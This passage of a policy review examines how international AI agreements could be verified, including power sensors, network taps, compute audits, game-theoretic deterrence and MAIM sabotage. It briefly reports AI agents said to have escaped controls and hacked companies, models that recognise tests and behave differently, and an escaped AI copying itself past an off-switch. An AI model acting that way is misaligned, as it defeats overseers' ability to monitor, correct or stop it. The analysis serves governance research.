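### How independent are the six layers?

A table like Dung and Mai's for alignment techniques can test the claim that the layers are independent. The one below is based on Baker and colleagues' descriptions of the layers, though some entries are matters of judgement.

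| Layer | Host cooperates | Chips or devices are secure | Trusted cluster does the analysis | Many people know the truth | Violations are large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | partly | needed | partly | not needed | partly |
| Network taps | needed | needed | needed | not needed | partly |
| Analog sensors | needed | needed | needed | not needed | needed |
| Whistleblowers | mostly | not needed | not needed | needed | needed |
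| Interviews | needed | not needed | not needed | needed | needed |
| National intelligence | not needed | not needed | not needed | helps | needed |

The layers fall into two groups of three. If a state can defeat secure hardware, the chip features, taps and sensors could all fail, though inspectors could at least buy taps and sensors from suppliers they trust. If a small team can do the forbidden work, whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence gathering become less useful. A failure in one group is only weak evidence of a failure in the other, which is the strongest part of the case for independence.

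Six independent layers that each missed 30% of violations would together miss only 0.07%. If the three layers in each of the two groups always failed together, the six would work no better than two and would miss 9%. The real figure is probably between these, as long as no single condition defeats both groups.

One such condition arises when the host government stops cooperating. It could remove the taps and sensors, end the interviews and punish whistleblowers in a single decision, much as Russia stopped three layers of New START at once. Intelligence and satellites would remain, as would any chips designed to refuse forbidden work, provided nobody could break their locks. Unlike a shared blind spot, this failure would be obvious to the other parties, although they would not know how far the forbidden work had gone. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate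 as a violation.

Taps and sensors also rely on the same trusted cluster. A mistake in its software could make an honest declaration look false, or a false one look honest, whichever device had collected the data. The rules on dangerous abilities also link the technical layers, because every layer would have to test the same models. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, secure chips and a secure cluster will both accurately report a misleading result. Baker and colleagues suggest using different test questions on separate equipment, which would help against a badly chosen test but less against a model that recognises tests in general.

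The claim is weakest for hidden data centres, because taps and sensors reveal nothing about a building where nobody has installed them. To cover this gap, Baker and colleagues add two mechanisms to these layers. Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, or makers could lock servers so that they cannot do forbidden work. Locks inside the chips would serve the same purpose, but inspectors would still have to find the chip factories, and perhaps older clusters without locks, mainly through people and satellites. The technical layers therefore depend on the others to deal with hidden data centres, where a government is most likely to cheat.

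Tracking chips is already difficult. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls and assesses whether devices that verify a chip's location could help. Cloud companies could provide useful records, as banks do for financial regulators. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the comparison with banks does not hold for organisations that run chips on their own premises, because no intermediary sees what they do.

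### Tests and prototypes in 2026

Analog sensors produced some of the clearest results of 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current a chip drew while running 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families new to it. When the researchers disguised the training in some ways unfamiliar to the software, detection fell as low as 48%. A second test raised detection to at least 98%.

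Kimpson's own detector learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. A sensor made 23.4 hours of recordings of the electrical current in one Nvidia H200 chip. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

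One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate the 20,000 chips in the example would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine signals from many chips before they could act on them. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

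The detector has to learn what permitted work looks like from recordings made on the host's chips. If those recordings are incomplete, it may raise constant alarms, but inspectors will at least know that something is wrong. If somebody has corrupted them, it can miss forbidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the detector with training they arrange themselves. These checks require people with access to the building, so the layer is not purely technical.

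The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Frontier training involves far larger models spread across thousands of chips. The disguises in the experiment also didn't adapt to the detector, whereas a hostile government's would. The result shows that the physical signal carries useful information, which makes the sensor layer more credible than it was when Baker and colleagues published their framework. It doesn't yet show that the layer would work in a large data centre.

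*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by some of the same researchers, derives an upper limit on the undeclared computing that could fit within a given power record. Kimpson reports that the limit becomes much tighter once inspectors can re-run the declared work. Power sensors are therefore much more effective when inspectors also have a trusted cluster on which to re-run it.

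Progress on network taps has been mainly theoretical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of all the data passing through and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the company keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick some fingerprints at random and ask the company to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where changed data would no longer match its fingerprint.

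The inspectors would not need to check much. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of finding a false record even if only one in a thousand was false, however many records there were. If half the records were false, ten checks would give them a 99.9% chance. Both figures assume that each check reliably recognises a false record, which requires the secure facility to reproduce the original computation closely. Researchers are still working on that.

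The device contains no processor that both sides must trust. Passive splitters in the optical cables let each side watch the other's equipment, and both sides contribute to any random numbers the device uses. Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach because a 2026 survey of ways to check chip manufacturing found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A flaw in a shared chip would therefore affect their tap layer less than the table above suggests.

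The design still needs a hardware demonstration, which Cankaya and colleagues expect to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. It also depends on somebody physically guarding the data centre to ensure that it has no other connection. The device mainly stops the results of undeclared work from leaving, and Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps inside the data centre to observe the work itself. The design does not address hidden data centres.

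*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies start with simpler reports. They would regularly publish how they divide their computing between developing AI, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips would need such accounts. Even a rule that delayed a company's own use of a new model would fail if the company had chips that nobody was effectively monitoring. Policies that never mention chips therefore depend on the same assumption that computing can be counted.

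The accounts would not yet be good enough for an adversarial treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) conclude that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of verification to develop first. Inference-only verification would show that chips only run permitted, finished models, which could support a complete pause in training. Training verification would allow some training and check that it stayed within agreed limits, which is probably harder. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends beginning with inference-only verification. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports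 the work but warns against making it the main technical and political bet. If governments agreed to let some training continue, a system built only for a total pause would not fit the agreement. In *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, Larsen (2026) says that the project still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

The field has grown quickly. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a verification workshop in May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which divides the options into human oversight, technical proofs and checks on infrastructure. It finds that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

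### Inspectors instead of unfinished technology

If governments wanted an agreement soon, they might have to rely on inspectors where the technology was not ready. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace missing tools. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately. Chips could instead prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but this method needs better protection against tampering.

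Verifiers would follow chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, while one training run can be spread across many smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips could therefore matter.

Relying on physical access replaces an assumption about technology with one about politics. Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume substantial political will. Their approach would make an agreement possible earlier but would add little protection if a host stopped cooperating.

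*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from more pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that companies can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing needed. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. The researchers reason that a system designed for these conditions should also work in easier ones. Their conclusions depend strongly on the kind of agreement.

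| Type of agreement | Verifiable if governments began in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | yes | yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | yes, with the same limit |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | no | maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | no | yes |
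| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

Harack and colleagues propose regulating data centres by installing simple, single-purpose verification devices and building a data centre that all parties have checked, where they could analyse secret information without revealing it. This resembles Baker and colleagues' combination of external devices and a trusted cluster. Both proposals depend on engineers solving many of the same problems, so the two studies don't provide separate support for the idea that such a system would work.

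Inspectors can count chips now, but they can't reliably tell what a working chip is computing. This is why the Oxford report can answer "no" for regulating data centres while Scher and Thiergart claim that inspections could start at once. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause in training today would probably require governments to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres reopen. Inspectors can check an idle building far more easily than a busy one, but few governments would give up the chatbots, medical research and other services that the same chips provide.

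### Safeguards against abuse

Verification can do harm. Inspectors could steal trade secrets, rules could hold back useful research, and whoever controlled the locks on chips could gain power over every country that used those chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments could use verification tools for harmful purposes and that studies of verification could help people evade it.

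Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards to limit what inspectors learn. A test could return only "pass" or "fail", interviews could keep to a short list of agreed questions, and smaller computing users could stay outside the system altogether. AI auditors might examine secret code and then have their memories wiped, which is impossible with human auditors. However, it is unclear when AI would be reliable enough to do this. Several parties would have to approve switching off chips remotely.

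Other safeguards protect the host from sabotage. Both sides could examine open designs for taps and sensors, supervise their manufacture and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. They could also agree to use the same simple design everywhere, which would make the devices easier for rivals to trust but common-cause failure more likely. Approving two designs from different teams would reduce that risk but double the amount of checking.

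Secrecy creates a similar difficulty. If governments publish how a detector works, outside experts can find its mistakes, but so can anyone trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues think the best arrangement may combine public methods with confidential ones.

These researchers also did not try to list every mechanism or decide who should carry out the inspections. They expect states will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Even perfect verification would show only that a party had followed the rules, and governments still don't know which technical rules would keep AI safe. That gap remains in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in March, says AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them.

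### When dangerous systems need fewer chips

Falling compute requirements would weaken the six layers in different ways. Sensors are the most exposed because they measure with a margin of error. Suppose a company with a million chips can account for all but 6% of its computing, the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. That leaves the work of 60,000 chips unexplained. A dangerous system that needs 100,000 chips is too large to hide in that amount, but if the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, the system will be small enough to hide in less than six months. The unexplained amount also grows as companies buy more chips.

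Security features and network taps might do better, since they can observe the details of small jobs as well as large ones. But they help only on chips that have them, and smaller projects are easier to move to chips without them. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only specialised AI chips and leave open whether ordinary processors or consumer graphics chips could also be used to violate an agreement. MIRI considers most of those chips too weak to need monitoring at present, but expects governments to widen the definition of AI hardware as algorithms improve. Even the Oxford report, which makes pessimistic assumptions, focuses its proposals on specialised chips, arguing that AI will always need computing hardware and that specialised chips do the work much better.

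The effect on whistleblowing and interviews depends on how the violation changes. A project that spreads across thousands of ordinary machines may involve more people who could report it, while one that shrinks to a few machines in one room may involve very few. AI is also taking over much of the work of AI engineers, which could remove witnesses even from large projects. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and maintenance staff, and suggest that developers might have to train the AI systems doing the engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Verification would then depend on an assumption about how AI systems behave instead of one about whether people are willing to talk.

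A fall in compute needs could therefore defeat both groups of layers at once, because a few people with a few chips could then do what now takes a large company. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system can hold back a fixed level of AI ability forever. They see the purpose of verification as watching the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments that needed more time could restrict chip manufacturing and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, but the researchers warn that this would be costly.

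## What would still protect states if verification failed?

Inspectors could miss a secret AI project because it used few chips, or the host government could expel them. Other states would then have to rely on protections that need less information. A state may keep its promises because it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking them, or because it fears an attack on its data centres. If it breaks them anyway, other states can still limit the harm from a dangerous system.

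### Reciprocity before AGI arrives

Two rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can each keep a promise for as long as the other does. Game theorists have shown that the threat of ending cooperation can be enough to sustain it if both sides care about the future and neither knows when the dealings will end. If they do know, each side gains by cheating in the last round because no punishment can follow. Cheating then becomes worthwhile in the round before as well, and so on back to the first. An AI agreement with a fixed expiry date would have this weakness.

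An AI race could also end without warning. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country either proceeds cautiously or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because accidents, misuse and war become more likely. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first.

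Suppose A is 100, B is 20, c is 10 and x is 25%. These numbers are invented. The table gives the expected payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerates | 70 | 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although joint caution would have given them 60. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from accelerating alone, is greater than c. The gain here is 20, so if c were 30, accelerating alone would bring only 50, and neither country would want to be the first to break a promise. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

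Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In one version, a country that accelerates gets a head start for one round, after which its rival accelerates too and never goes back. Leaving aside the profits from ordinary AI along the way, cheating is worth 50 + 20q, where q is the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds. Caution is worth 60, so cheating pays only if q is above 50%. In general, caution is better when

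c > q(0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year. If the rival responds to cheating after one year, the chance that AGI arrives before the response (q) is 20%, and cheating is worth 54. If the rival needs four years, q is 59% and cheating is worth about 62. Reciprocity can therefore work with slow verification, but not if verification takes the five years that scientists needed to expose the new CFC-11 production.

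The model probably makes cooperation look somewhat easier than it is. It assumes that accelerating does not bring AGI sooner. If cheating raised the yearly chance of AGI to 30%, a two-year head start would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. The model also assumes that both countries agree on the danger. A government that put c at 5 would cheat whenever q was above 25%.

Critics of reciprocity can also object that nobody can punish a state that has already won. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement to punish any defector by more than the advantage it gained. The agreement would also give a future superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) instructions for remedying the cheating that created it. This would deter a state only if it expected its own AI to honour the agreement, and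 a state that expected this would probably try to train the AI not to.

Root (2026) is less optimistic about repetition. In the models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, repeated dealings make the rivalry between the United States and China less stable. The two states can sabotage each other, and mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome even though cooperation would bring more growth. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions when Root adds shared catastrophic risks, which correspond to a larger c.

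### Access to chips as a reward

A supplier can also reward compliance with something its partner needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. A chip could also report its location, or work in a large cluster only with permission. The proposal is meant to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists, but the members of an agreement could use the same features to reward one another for complying.

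If verification fails, a supplier can't tell which partners deserve punishment. Chip licences that lapse by default avoid this problem, because a supplier can renew them only for states that have shown they comply. A state that expelled its inspectors would lose the use of its chips, and nobody would have to prove that it had cheated. This wouldn't work against a state that deceived its inspectors, since the supplier would keep renewing its licences.

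The reward works only if the partner cannot break the locks, or make or buy equally good chips. A government that fears losing its supply has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and once it succeeds, the supplier has nothing to withhold. The partner may also suspect that the supplier will switch off the partner's chips in an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring several parties to approve any refusal would ease that suspicion, but it would also let a cheater's allies block the refusal.

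In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control is unsuitable for AI because inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets to tell military systems from civilian ones. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose standards make military systems recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. Companies would join to charge governments higher prices and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. These incentives could work without much trust between governments, but a secret military project could still use civilian hardware.

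### Drexler's argument from uncertainty

Reciprocity and conditional benefits both depend on somebody being able to observe at least some cheating. Drexler (2025) argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of winning an AI race, so each should prefer an arrangement that keeps it safe whoever is ahead. This reason for restraint does not depend on observing cheating.

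The uncertainty has several sources, and Drexler expects it to last. Experts disagree about what current AI can do, and AI is speeding up its own development in directions they can't predict. States also don't know what their rivals have stolen. In 2023, for example, Americans discovered that a Chinese hacking operation known as Volt Typhoon had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. Even a real technical lead might not bring victory, since new weapons often perform unexpectedly in war.

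In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives illustrative payoffs of 95 to each side if both cooperate, 100 to a state that wins dominance and −100 to a state that loses. If racing always ended in winning or losing, a state should race only if its chance of winning was above 97.5%. That threshold depends heavily on the value of cooperation, and would fall to 75% if cooperation were worth 50. Drexler concedes that the small difference between 95 and 100 reflects material welfare and may undervalue goals such as recovering sacred territory.

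Governments must also believe that cooperation is possible, and Drexler thinks most don't. Drexler argues that advanced AI will eventually let states build defensive weapons on a huge scale and verify that they are defensive. States could keep competing for now and change course when these tools arrive. Until then, a state that understood this possibility could put pressure on its rival by warning of dangers that follow from the race itself. Such a warning is more believable than a threat of punishment that would also hurt the state making it. But Drexler's long-term arrangement also relies on verification. If verification failed, cooperation would be worth much less than 95.

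Uncertainty can also frighten states into attacking. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the main danger is in the ambiguous years before AGI, when governments may misjudge what their rivals have. Karl Mueller adds that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Drexler partly agrees, writing that a state could respond in extreme ways, possibly with nuclear weapons, if it believes it is losing.

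These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A state is less inclined to race when it is unsure who would win, but more inclined to strike when it is unsure what its rival is doing. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival will soon dominate it. It would lose 100 if that happened, but only 15 if it attacked to prevent it. Waiting would lose it 20 on average, so it attacks, although the rival was probably no threat. If inspections reduced the chance to 5%, it would lose only 5 on average by waiting and would hold back. Drexler's argument is therefore weakest when verification has failed.

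A series of crisis exercises suggests that uncertainty alone does not lead everyone to cooperate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised an American president. They first heard that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who expected the first mover to gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive responses, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The exercises cover only the American side, and real leaders may behave differently.

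### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to control this fear by making sabotage predictable. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project first. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. They argue that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because these states have both the motive and the means for sabotage. It needs no treaty, so it could outlast one. They suggest a ladder of steps:

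1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To deter a dangerous project by threatening to attack it, a state must be able to detect the project in time and damage it, and must make clear what would provoke an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, and points out that states could increase both.

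#### Detecting a dangerous project

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to AI progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report, or they could miss it because it happened in one of many scattered laboratories. Spying can itself raise tension, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal its methods.

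Poor intelligence could make most attacks mistaken. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are bids for dominance, and a spy agency flags 80% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Only 30% of the flagged projects would then be real bids. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They recommend inspections and regular talks to reduce mistakes. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal as a whole, but it weakens the case for MAIM as a backup. If inspections fail, states are left with only unstructured sabotage and the false alarms that Arnold describes.

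#### Keeping data centres vulnerable

MAIM also requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and to build data centres far from cities.

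In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. A saboteur may also be afraid to act, since a 2018 American policy document said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response.

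Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most AI companies is poor, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They do not expect the vulnerability to last forever, but MAIM needs to delay superintelligence for only some years, until states can agree on something more stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects the arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will change what a project needs. It warns that a long stand-off could make AI more dangerous if states, while policing their rivals, trained systems to strongly favour their own side.

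#### Agreeing on a threshold

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious threshold, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. AI advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. David Abecassis objects that such a fleet might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years to respond, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds.

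They also argue that a threshold need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying where the line is, and nobody has tried to find it. But everyone would notice an attack that blacked out a country, whereas the change from AI-assisted to fully automated research will probably be gradual and hidden inside companies, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether it had happened.

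#### Whether the threat would deter

Even if every leader believes the threat of sabotage, it might not stop a determined state. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try unless an attack would do further damage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the project would take money away from research, and that rivals could reserve the harshest sabotage for the riskiest methods. A state might then choose a safer route to advanced AI even if it would not stop.

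MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it does not need retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that some comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced, such as Wildeford and Delaney's worry that a state might not know who had attacked it or be able to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison also shows a drawback, since the attacks of June 2025 damaged Iran's enrichment plants but caused inspectors to lose access to the bombed sites.

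James Fearon, in the RAND collection, questions the fear behind MAIM. He argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, nuclear-armed states would remain safe from invasion even after losing an AI race, and would have less reason to sabotage the winner. States without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

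#### Alternatives since 2025

RAND researchers have since proposed strategies that rely less on threats. Mazarr calls MAIM "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up technically and prepare its society for accidents and attacks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that there is no single moment when a rival must strike. If it arrives suddenly, a promise of restraint will be hard to keep.

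*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) describes a flare-up between the two nuclear powers and says the danger of misjudgement is no longer only theoretical. A US–China channel for AI incidents could help in such a crisis, but only if both governments used it in time.

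### Limiting harm after a failure

#### Switching off a dangerous system

If a dangerous AI system appears despite promises and threats, someone may have to switch it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut such a system's electricity fast enough. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

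A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials could identify. Even then, it might not work, because data centres can run on backup power, as they did when they lost grid power in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should order a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began escaping controls inside OpenAI in May 2026 and reached the internet, and that in July they hacked other companies. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, so an emergency plan that begins with a public report would have started about two months after the first escape. Yudkowsky and colleagues campaign against building superintelligence, but this delay matters whatever one thinks of their views.

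Companies' own preparations may also be weakening. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026), who works for the campaign group ControlAI, writes that OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk level in the company's safety framework. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments.

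#### Defending computers and public health

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to prevent a cybersecurity crisis after one of its models showed hacking abilities comparable to a state's. AI that finds software weaknesses can help defenders as well as attackers, but defenders benefit only if they install the repairs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that electricity and water companies may leave software unrepaired for years, because their systems can't stop running or the original supplier has gone out of business. Web browsers are easier to protect because they are updated often. Cyber defence may therefore improve least where an attack would do the most harm.

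Biological defence is harder still, because a pathogen spreads by itself and a vaccine or treatment takes time to develop. Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens, but their screening may miss a new one. AI companies can block dangerous requests, but this does not help once someone has an unprotected model. Drexler suggests that advanced AI could one day monitor gene synthesis everywhere and stop the production of dangerous organisms, but acknowledges that intervention on this scale immediately suggests a surveillance state.

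#### Measures held in reserve

States could also prepare last-resort measures. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an off-switch that would let several governments jointly disable AI projects. Chip licences could serve the same purpose if the parties agreed in advance to let them lapse in an emergency. Both would be less likely than an air strike to start a war, but governments would have to set them up before the crisis. An off-switch would also be an attractive target for hackers, and an escaped AI system could copy itself to chips that don't have the switch.

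#### Resilience as a reason to hold back

Preparation can also affect which country leads in AI. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which accidents and disruption count against each country's gains. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that doesn't reach advanced AI first pull ahead later.

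If resilience raised the second country's payoff in the example above from 20 to 70, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 20 to 7.5, below the shared loss of 10. Breaking a promise of joint caution would then leave a country worse off even if nobody detected it. But resilience could also make accidents less harmful. If that reduced the shared loss from 10 to 5, undetected cheating would again be worthwhile. Resilience therefore supports restraint only if it reduces the fear of coming second by more than it reduces the fear of disaster.

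### Which protections fail together

The table compares the protections under four conditions. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Protection | Cheating stays hidden | A party leaves | Dangerous AI needs few chips | One state gains a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | fails | fails | weakened | fails |
| Conditional access to chips | weakened | holds unless the supplier leaves | fails | fails |
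| Doubt about winning | weakened | holds | holds | fails |
| Threat of sabotage | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Resilience | holds | holds | weakened | weakened |

Reciprocity and sabotage are poor backups for failed inspections, because a state can't respond to a project it hasn't found. National intelligence may still find one, but then the protection depends on intelligence alone. Sabotage is more useful when a government openly leaves an agreement, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. The other states would know that it had left, and could still see its large data centres.

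Resilience is the only protection in the table that never fails completely. Well-protected hospitals and power stations are useful no matter who built the dangerous system or whether anyone expected it. But resilience doesn't stop anyone from building such a system, and it might do little against an AI much more capable than the people defending against it.

### Where the protections conflict

A threat of sabotage can make states refuse inspections. Inspectors learn where a rival's chips are, how the site gets its power and who works there, all of which a saboteur also needs to know. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect the threat to make states more willing to accept inspections, because a state could avoid an attack by proving that its data centres do harmless work.

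Inspections could make the host safer or less safe, depending on how much they reassure the rival and how much they help it attack. Suppose that without inspections a rival has a 10% chance of attacking out of fear, and half of such attacks succeed. The host then has a 5% chance of losing its project. If inspections reduce the chance of an attack to 4% but raise the success rate to 90%, the risk falls to 3.6%. If they reduce the chance of an attack only to 6%, the risk rises to 5.4%, and the host is safer without inspectors. Inspections that reveal only whether the work is allowed would reassure the rival without showing it how to attack.

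Covert sabotage can also undermine reciprocity. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues think saboteurs could escape notice. A government whose training run failed by accident might blame its rival and retaliate. A supplier that punishes a partner by cutting off its chips also loses influence over it, because the partner no longer has a supply to protect.

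The sharpest disagreement is over protecting data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that no rival is tempted to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening as a sign of hostile intent, because it removes the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. Dispersal would also make verification harder, since satellites find large sites much more easily than small ones. Governments can avoid this conflict by protecting society instead of data centres. Repairing the software that runs water systems or preparing hospitals for an epidemic does not hide chips or affect a rival's ability to inspect or sabotage an AI project.

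## Which forms of AI cooperation exist now, and could one survive the loss of another?

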